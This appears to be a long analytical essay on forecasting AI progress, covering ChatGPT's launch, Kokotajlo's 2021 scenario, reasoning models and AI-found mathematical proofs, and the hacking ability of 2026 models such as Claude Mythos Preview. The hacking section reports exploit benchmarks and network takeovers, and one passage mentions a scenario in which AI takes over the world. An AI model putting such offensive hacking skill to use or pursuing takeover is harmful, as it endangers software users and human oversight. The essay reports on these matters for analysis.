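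Nobody can say exactly how much free access, the chat window and better answers each contributed to the growth in use, because the public got all three on the same day. The closest comparison is davinci-003, which belonged to the same GPT-3.5 family as ChatGPT and had similar training, but was a tool for developers and never became widely known. That suggests the website mattered more than the last improvements to the model. But a free website for the original GPT-3 would probably have disappointed most visitors, who would have had to learn how to prompt it.

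### What OpenAI's staff expected

ChatGPT's developers knew all of its ingredients, had used the finished product for months, and chose the launch date themselves. They only had to predict how the public would respond, and they badly misjudged it.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. In the passage that Willison (2023) quotes, the highest guess was 100,000, which was too low by a factor of at least ten. The story comes from one employee, but it fits Altman's remark, quoted by Kahn, that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

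OpenAI had nearly dropped the project. Greg Brockman, its president, told Kahn that the first testers were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about. The company turned to chatbots for experts in particular fields, but lacked the data to train them, and released ChatGPT almost as a last resort. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told *Forbes* in an interview quoted by Willison. Schulman and Fedus remember the testers as more enthusiastic. All these accounts date from after the launch, and a company has reasons to describe a hit as a lucky accident. Still, the low bets and the near-cancellation are hard to explain if many people inside OpenAI had expected a sensation.

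Their doubts were reasonable. Fedus said he knew "the odds were stacked against us" because so many people had already tried to build a general-purpose chatbot. Forecasters are usually advised to reason this way, starting with how often similar projects have succeeded. Usage figures also supported their doubts, since only 8.4 percent of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type were chat.

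The staff had also grown used to the technology. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that they worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising outsiders might find them. By then they had also seen a better model, GPT-4, which finished its main training in August 2022. Schulman told Patel that people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while after seeing the first tuned versions of GPT-4. Expertise in the ingredients did little to help predict how people who had never used a language model would react to one.

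### Kokotajlo's essay of August 2021

Almost 16 months before the launch, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a fictional history of AI up to 2026. He started with 2022 and wrote each later year as if the events of the earlier ones had happened. He wanted each year to be the most plausible continuation he could think of, but he expected reality to depart from the story quickly.

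In the 2022 of *What 2026 looks like*, the big companies have models about the size of GPT-3 that also learn from images, and they typically fine-tune them to answer questions correctly or to chat. The chatbots are "fun to talk to but erratic", and intellectuals consider them shallow, but people pay for them because they are fun. The hype is "insane" in 2023 and fades in 2024, when most people who want a chatbot already have one. By 2026, hundreds of millions of people in the scenario talk to chatbots regularly, mostly for help with everyday tasks.

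Kokotajlo later explained his reasoning in an interview, Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He thought the obvious next step for a model that predicts text well was to tune it to write text well, which gives a chatbot. After that, he expected developers to let the model write notes to itself while working out an answer, and then to have several models check and call on one another. He based the size and cost of the models on published trends, including a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, though he assumed that costs would fall about 50 percent faster than she forecast. He seems to have paid less attention to existing chatbots. A day after publishing, he added a note that he had just learned of a Chinese chatbot market with ten million active users.

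On the four-step foresight test, Kokotajlo's essay does better than anything written before AlexNet, the transformer or GPT-3. He named the large models and the fine-tuning, combined them, described the result and gave the year. He didn't name human ratings as the method for 2022, although rewards for well-received answers appear in later years of the story. His description of the result is also a little vague. His chatbots of 2022 were mostly entertainment, whereas ChatGPT was free, worked only with text, and was used by many people for homework and programming from the first day. His user figure for 2026 was too low, since ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by September of that year. ChatGPT also reached a million users in five days, which the essay gave readers no reason to expect.

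### Grading the essay

In February 2025 a reader graded every checkable statement in the parts of the essay about 2022, 2023 and 2024.

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Sum of the three years | Total as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| Partly correct or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 | 35 |

The published total of 35 doesn't match the totals for the three grades, 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33. The cause is probably harmless. The grader first found 33 predictions, then used an AI model to search the text and found two more about 2022. If those two were the partly correct one and the wrong one for 2022, the grader must have added them to that year's figures and to the grand total, but not to the totals for the two grades. The share of correct predictions is 54 percent with 35 predictions and 58 percent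 with 33, so the mistake changes little. The published average of 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 2 doesn't fit either count, and the yearly figures give 1.34.

The grader's method matters more than the arithmetic. The grader spent about an hour on the task, relied mostly on intuition and gave "the hype is building" the same weight as a figure for the largest training run. Hindsight could also have made vague sentences look like hits. The grader marked the prediction of fading hype and slowing growth in 2024 as one of the worst misses, but another reader thought it was exactly right. The fall in accuracy, from 78 percent of predictions correct for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024, is probably more reliable than the overall percentage, because the same person graded all three years in the same way.

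Later assessments came from people closer to Kokotajlo. *Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 blog post that presented his next scenario, says that "he got it all right" but lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024, and an AI matched people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he had written. Collier went through the essay with Kokotajlo in 2026 and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo agreed that he had been too optimistic about how fast companies could build chip factories. He said he was probably also wrong to predict that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political territories. He had expected assistants to learn from video games, but companies trained them mainly on mathematics, programming and web research. He was most accurate about what developers would do next with language models,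 and several of his worst predictions were about how society would react.

### What one good forecaster can show

People discuss Kokotajlo's essay today because it turned out well. Suppose 50 people had each published such a history in 2021, and each had a 2 percent chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one of them would succeed is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 percent. The 35 predictions are also not separate tests, because most of them follow from one assumption, that companies would keep enlarging and tuning language models. Someone who got that right would get many of the predictions right.

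But there were fewer than 50 such essays. Kokotajlo knew of no other forecast that was similarly detailed and more plausible, and he challenged future critics to produce one written in 2021. He wrote his for a workshop where others also wrote scenarios, which a fair count would have to include. Because he had so few rivals, luck is a less convincing explanation for his accuracy, though he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

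A reader posted a rival forecast, made in half an hour, in the comments under the essay. The reader correctly predicted that AI models would pass the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam in 2023, but also predicted that the best models would get only about 40 percent on a benchmark of competition mathematics in 2024, which was much too low. Kokotajlo later recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic found his essay "about right" when it came out. If he remembers correctly, a small group already expected tuned chatbots, and he was the one who wrote the prediction down with dates. That would make his foresight less unusual but strengthen the case that informed people could see the combination coming. Expert surveys are a better way to find out how widely such people shared this view, because they put the same question to many people in advance.

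*What 2026 looks like* also ends just before its boldest claim. Kokotajlo wrote in a later comment on the essay that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. Readers may trust him because of what he wrote about chatbots, but nobody has been able to check this claim yet.

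## Reasoning models and mathematical proofs from 2024 to 2026

Training on human ratings made language models pleasant to talk to but did little to improve their mathematics. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, solved about 12 percent of the problems in the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed.

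The five ingredients that went into this progress all existed in some form by spring 2022: written step-by-step reasoning, training on a model's own correct answers, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, more compute at answering time, and the proof checker Lean.

### Writing out the steps

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to answer a long sum at once, it must do nearly all the work before it writes the first digit. Writing down intermediate results gives it another round of calculation with every token, and it can read those results back as it continues.

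In *Show Your Work* (November 2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". For example, the models learned to add two long numbers digit by digit and note each carry. GPT-3 had often got such sums wrong. Two months later, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that very large models didn't need this training. They put eight worked solutions in the prompt, and the model wrote out its own steps in the same way. This chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of school word problems from 18 to 57 percent. Models with fewer than about ten billion parameters gained nothing or got worse, so a researcher who tried the idea on a small model would have dropped it.

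In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues turned the written steps into training data with a method they named STaR. A model writes out solutions to many problems whose answers are known. The program keeps the solutions that end in the right answer, trains the model on them, and repeats the process with the improved model. When the model fails, the program gives it the right answer, and the model tries to write a solution that leads to it. With this method, a model with six billion parameters nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size on common-sense questions, but it solved only 10.7 percent of the school word problems.

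### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering, but published few details of the method. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt each. Its score rose to 83 percent when it wrote 64 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer, and to 93 percent when a second program picked the best of 1,000 solutions.

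Training raised the score from GPT-4o's 12 percent to 74 percent, and extra compute at answering time added as many as 19 more points. OpenAI also published curves showing that accuracy rose steadily each time it multiplied the compute used for either training or answering. The scaling laws of 2020 covered only training compute.

### One training round of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how such a model can be trained. It first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, from its own language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without training it on worked solutions written by people. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero's rewards came only from fixed rules. A program compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the code the model had written, and checked that the reasoning was between the right markers. The training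 didn't use human raters or reward models, which InstructGPT had needed.

Suppose the problem is "How many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by 7 but not by 3?" There are 142 multiples of 7, and 47 of them are also multiples of 3, so the answer is 95. The model writes four solutions, and each gets a reward *r* of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average:

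A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

| Solution | Answer | Reward | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the multiples of 21 correctly | 95 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Forgets to subtract them | 142 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Has the right method but counts 48 multiples of 21 | 94 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Guesses | 100 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make every token of the first solution slightly more likely and every token of the other three slightly less likely. It caps the size of the change and applies a penalty like InstructGPT's. The near miss in the third row gets the same reward as the guess in the fourth, and a lucky guess of 95 would have earned the full reward. Over many problems, sound methods produce right answers more often than guesses do, so training makes sound methods more likely.

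If all four solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the method works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek used groups of 16. A model that solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time, which was R1-Zero's average on the AIME before this training, has a 93 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is 1.6 percent, and nearly all the compute is wasted. The recipe was public, but few models were good enough to benefit from it, which is probably a large part of why more than two years passed between STaR and o1.

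In DeepSeek's January 2025 paper, training raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The final score was 77.9 percent in the revised version that *Nature* published in September. Choosing the most common of many answers gave 86.7 percent. DeepSeek put the cost of this training and the later training at $294,000, on top of nearly $6 million for the base model. The same method raised a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, to only 47 percent.

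R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers addressed this by starting again with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, repeating the reinforcement learning, and then training the model on the best of its own solutions, much as in STaR. Another round of reinforcement learning made it more helpful and less harmful. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, about the same as o1.

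An outsider guessing o1's method would probably have included unnecessary parts. Two popular ideas at the time were a tree search like that of the Go program AlphaGo and a reward model that judged each step of a solution. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts per problem, base models solved at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions. In their tests, the training mostly made rare successes common. Someone who had sampled a 2023 model hundreds of times per problem might therefore have foreseen some of what a reasoning model would later do in one attempt.

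### Lean and its library

A program can check a numerical answer to an AIME problem, but most of mathematics consists of proofs, and a proof can read well and still be wrong. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013, is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Since 2017, volunteers have built Mathlib, a Lean library of definitions and theorems that reached about two million lines by 2025. They wanted to make mathematics more rigorous, and most of them weren't thinking about training AI.

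To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user has to supply a number whose double is the sum. If the first number is m + m and the second is n + n, the user supplies m + n. Lean checks that (m + m) + (n + n) equals (m + n) + (m + n), using rules for addition already proved in Mathlib. It rejects the proof if any step is missing.

In Lean, every proof must pass a small trusted program called the kernel. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers also recommend running separately written checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. In 2026, AI models became good enough at finding bugs to find several in the kernel and the other checkers. Breitner responded with a checker that has been formally proved correct.

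A checker can greatly raise the chance of a correct proof. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, a proof of 300 steps has about a 5 percent chance of being correct (0.99<sup>300</sup>). If the checker catches every error and the model gets one more try at each failed step, independent of the first, the failure rate per step falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a correct proof rises to 97 percent. In practice, second tries often repeat the first mistake, so the gain is smaller. Even so, the model, the checker and the extra compute achieve more together than separate tests of each would suggest.

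### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with Lean in July 2024. There was little Lean text to train on, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then trained on them by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get nine hours in all.

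A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the students' time limit. Their models wrote proofs in ordinary English and didn't use Lean. Anyone who had extrapolated from AlphaProof would have expected the gold-level score, but would have expected the models to use Lean to reach it. OpenAI's researchers said they had gone beyond rewarding clear-cut answers, because a proof of several pages can't be checked against a single number.

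In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of dots can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. At the start of August, AI's greatest successes in mathematics were still on problems that Paul Erdős had posed, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars.

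On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. A typical result took about three hours of compute, which the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000. The model had attempted 4,000 problems. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including failures. One result, which took more than three hours, showed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a quarter of the strip where mathematicians had not been able to rule them out.

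Several of the October proofs combined existing techniques in new ways. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Another contributor, Tim Santens, had considered the zeta function result "complete science fiction".

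Six weeks later, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had used two separate tools to confirm that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Without Lean, people would have needed years to check an argument of this length.

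| Result | Written reasoning | Reinforcement learning on checkable results | Extra compute at answering time | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, July 2024 | no, only Lean steps | yes | up to three days | yes |
| o1, September 2024 | yes | yes | up to 1,000 attempts | no |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | yes | yes | long answers, votes | no |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | yes | in part | hours | no |
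| OpenAI's 372 problems, October 2026 | yes | probably | about three hours | for 42 percent |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | probably | probably | unknown | yes |

### The size of the jump

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the analyst djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved within six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. At the earlier rate, 32 solutions would have taken over 34 years, so the jump is more than 33 years by AI Impacts' method. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) summarises the same analysis as 25 years of progress in six months. By either figure, the jump is moderate on AI Impacts' scale and far larger than AlexNet's.

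A longer record gives a similar result. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* finds that notable conjectures have had a half-life of about 100 years, or roughly a 0.7 percent chance each of being settled in any given year. At that rate, 100 such problems would yield about 0.35 solutions in six months. The actual number was about 90 times higher.

Two objections to the count, that AI mainly finds counterexamples and that people did much of the work, are weaker than they seem. Counterexamples are often easier to find than general proofs, but they made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues' figure for the October release is 21 percent. Some people certainly did do much of the work, and Epoch AI, a research group with its own list of unsolved problems, credits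 AI with a solution only if the core ideas were unambiguously the AI's own. But in the passage that Techno | Phil | oSoph quotes, djbinder counts 95 of the top 300 problems as resolved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI. For the purpose of foreseeing the jump, it matters little who deserves the credit for the other 88.

### Early forecasts of AI mathematics

In 2019, Daniel Selsam, Leonardo de Moura and several colleagues announced the IMO Grand Challenge, which called for an open-source AI that could take Olympiad problems written in Lean, return proofs in Lean and win gold within the students' time limit. The Challenge specified a result and one ingredient, Lean, but no date. The models that won gold in 2025 were not open-source and did not work in Lean, so the Challenge was a better guide to the milestone than to how it would be reached.

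In a 2020 paper, *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Christian Szegedy, then at Google, proposed that a neural network learn to translate ordinary mathematical texts into formal language while a second system learned to prove the translated statements, so that each supplied training material for the other. AlphaProof did something close to this four years later, though some details differed. For example, Szegedy wanted to work from images of pages. The paper gave no date, but by 2025 Szegedy was saying publicly that AI would be superhuman at mathematics by June 2026, which was too early by a few months at most.

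Formalisation also went faster than specialists had planned. In October 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a five-year project to formalise much of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, aiming to reduce it to results known in the 1980s. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that in September 2026 Claude formalised the theorem in 11 days.

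In an exchange that began in late 2021, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave less than 8 percent, and less than 4 percent that it could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent for gold. AI reached gold in 2025, but neither company's models solved that year's hardest problem. Yudkowsky's forecast for gold was better, but his probability was only about twice Christiano's, which is weak evidence about whose general views are better. Both had thought gold unlikely, and entrants in a 2021 forecasting contest also badly underestimated progress on competition mathematics.

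The best early forecast came from the mathematician Terence Tao, in a June 2023 essay for Microsoft. He expected that "2026-level AI, when used properly, will be a trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research, once it was combined with proof checkers, internet search and algebra software. A month later Noam Brown, who had built champion poker programs, announced that he was joining OpenAI to make language models spend more compute on each answer. He wrote that these answers might cost 1,000 times more, and asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

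| Text | Ingredients | Combination | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge, 2019 | only Lean | no | yes | no |
| Szegedy, 2020 | yes | yes | in part | no |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021–22 | no | no | yes | yes, at low odds |
| Tao, June 2023 | yes | yes | loosely | yes |
| Brown, July 2023 | yes | yes | as an example | no |

Tao's prediction passes all four steps if one accepts "trustworthy co-author" as a result readers could check. He got the year right, though he didn't mention reinforcement learning and, if anything, predicted too little.

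### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026 about open problems

Tao was right in 2023, but he was less successful at predicting the pace of progress. When Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard math problems, in November 2024, the best models scored about 2 percent, and Tao expected it to resist AI for at least several years. In December, OpenAI reported 25 percent for its new model o3, although Epoch AI later measured about 10 percent for the version that went on sale. In a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Tao expected teams of humans and AI to dominate mathematics "for a lot longer". Alpöge's work with Claude fits that prediction. But Williams reports that, not long before the proof, Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

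Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who has followed AI closely, bet in March 2025 that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that were as good as the year's best, at a cost no higher than a human expert's. He offered three-to-one odds. Early in 2026, months before AI first solved a famous problem, he wrote that he expected to lose. His forecast is useful because he had to state what would count as failure, and he changed his mind publicly while the outcome was still open.

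Late in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, whether another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. According to Williams, they gave it a 10 percent chance, and prediction markets also put low odds on the Riemann hypothesis. Events to which a good forecaster gives 10 percent should happen one time in ten, so this forecast alone proves little. It was also well above the historical base rate. At 0.7 percent a year for each problem, the chance that at least one of the five Millennium problems still open would be solved was about 3.5 percent over a whole year, and lower over the few months that were left. Even so, the superforecasters, Tao and the markets had not moved far enough from the base rate.

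People inside the companies had newer information. When OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten major problems, its researcher Yu Bai wrote that "this is going to be an avalanche" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). He had already tried the model on open questions of his own, while outsiders could only read the published results.

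### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had better access than almost any other outsider. He interviewed Tao in March 2026 and Brown in September. Between those interviews, he and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether people would understand an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and why everyday work is hard to turn into tasks for reinforcement learning. He therefore knew the ingredients and why they suited mathematics.

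Patel had still expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. On 13 November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that the past three months had changed his mind. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was influenced most by the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by the time he wrote, AI had solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours.

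In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) explains his earlier caution. He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He still believes this, but he was wrong to expect the weakness to slow progress on well-defined problems as well. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says of the 2026 results that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either.

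Patel's new forecast may be no more reliable than his old one. He corrected an underestimate with three months of evidence from mathematics, the field that best suited these ingredients, so the new forecast could be too high. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI does best, because companies care more about measured improvements than about theory. But Lean can check a proof in minutes or hours, whereas a new training method may need an expensive run before anyone knows whether it works at scale, as the transformer did. Williams thinks the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

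Even Brown, who had described the combination in 2023, seems to have been surprised by how well it worked. Patel (2026) quotes him in *Noam Brown* as saying "we never want to be in a situation again" of underestimating the AI.

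## Hacking ability in 2026: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before similar models became common.

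Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model, which had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

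A company can gain from describing its product as dangerously powerful, so some people suspected exaggeration. But *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for a small group of companies. If two competitors reached this level at nearly the same time, they probably had the same ingredients.

### Test results

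The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. In its simpler tests, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could pass the expert-level versions of these tests before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time. AISI also built The Last Ones, a practice company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, and did so in three of ten attempts.

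Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported three further comparisons in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw.

| Test | Comparison model | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 22 |
| ExploitBench: flaws in a browser component, out of 41, that let the model run any code it chose | 0 (every other model in the standard set-up) | 21 |
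| ExploitGym: working exploits for 898 known flaws, with two hours for each | 15 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 157 |
| SCONE-bench: simulated theft from 12 flawed cryptocurrency programs | about $20 million (next best model) | $35 million |

The tests were easier than real attacks in some respects. AISI's network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the ExploitGym figures come from runs with common protections switched off. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

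AISI's first results also understate the model. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), AISI first tested an early version, although the Glasswing partners had had a stronger one since 7 April. AISI tested the stronger version in May. It captured The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, which the early version had never captured, in three. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, instead presented this as an improvement within a month of the launch. The early version was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which explains why some people saw no leap.

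### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's review, published in June, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It measures exploitation with a single index that combines about fifteen benchmarks. An index of this kind estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability by choosing the values that best fit all the scores. A good result on a hard benchmark can therefore raise a model's ability estimate even if the model has no scores on the easy ones. A plain average would have been misleading, because few models had scores on every benchmark and some benchmarks were much harder than others.

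Epoch AI drew a straight line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Extending the line would have predicted a model as good as Mythos Preview around November 2026. Seven months is a very small jump on AI Impacts' scale, smaller even than AlexNet's three to six years. But the earlier trend was so steep that seven months of progress separated models that almost never produced a full exploit from one that often did.

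Before April, nobody could have measured this jump well, because the public benchmarks were too easy. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on two of them. Much of its measured lead comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which outside researchers released only after the announcement.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws reported in 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), attributes a rise of more than 1,000 percent for some critical software to the new models. But the partners had also just received up to $100 million worth of computing to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that budget.

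Two other pieces of evidence made Epoch AI cautious. The security company AISLE reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but AISLE had picked out the relevant code for them, which is much easier than searching a whole program. In curl, a data-transfer tool that people and AI programs had already checked very thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too. Its clearest advantages were that it reported fewer false flaws and better judged which were serious, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it.

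### The ingredients and who has confirmed them

In hacking, as in proving theorems in Lean, a computer can check whether an attempt worked. A language model that has learned from large amounts of code can guess where a program might contain a mistake. Agent software lets the model run commands, read the results and continue for hours. Ordinary security tools, such as memory checkers that report when a program uses memory it shouldn't, show whether the guess was right. These automatic checks can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Each wrong guess uses few resources, so it helps to keep trying. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

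Security tools are decades old, and coding agents were already popular products in 2025. Developers have published less about how they trained the models.

| Ingredient | What developers have confirmed | What outsiders infer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of code | Anthropic credits coding skill | that most of it came from public code |
| Long-running agents | Anthropic credits autonomy | how much came from the model and how much from the agent software |
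| Reinforcement learning on checkable software tasks | Moonshot, a Chinese developer, for its own model | that Anthropic's training was similar |
| Security tools | developers and testers let models use them | how much worse a model would do without them |
| A larger model | nothing about its size | that size explains much of the jump |

Anthropic did not set out to teach the model to hack. harshitrathod (2026), a blogger, quotes its statement that the ability was "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on any security-related tasks. The quoted statement doesn't establish this, because a large collection of programming tasks can include some about security even if nobody intends to teach the model to hack. Anthropic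 had also worked in 2025 on improving an earlier model's ability to find and fix flaws, that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it may have reused some of that training.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi thinks the model fits the earlier trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed. In this view, the unusual event was that Anthropic could make its models larger again. The model also improved in many fields at once, which is some evidence for a general cause. According to harshitrathod, Anthropic's own index of overall ability was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one places the bend in the curve. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model.

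### Removing security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to let anyone download its parameters. During training, the company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws kept rising. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which is a generous reading because someone had included those security tasks.

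Moonshot then removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It measured the effect with its own test of writing exploits for recently published flaws, allowing three attempts at each. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports 33.3 percent for the predecessor, Kimi K3, and 85.7 percent for a rival model from DeepSeek.

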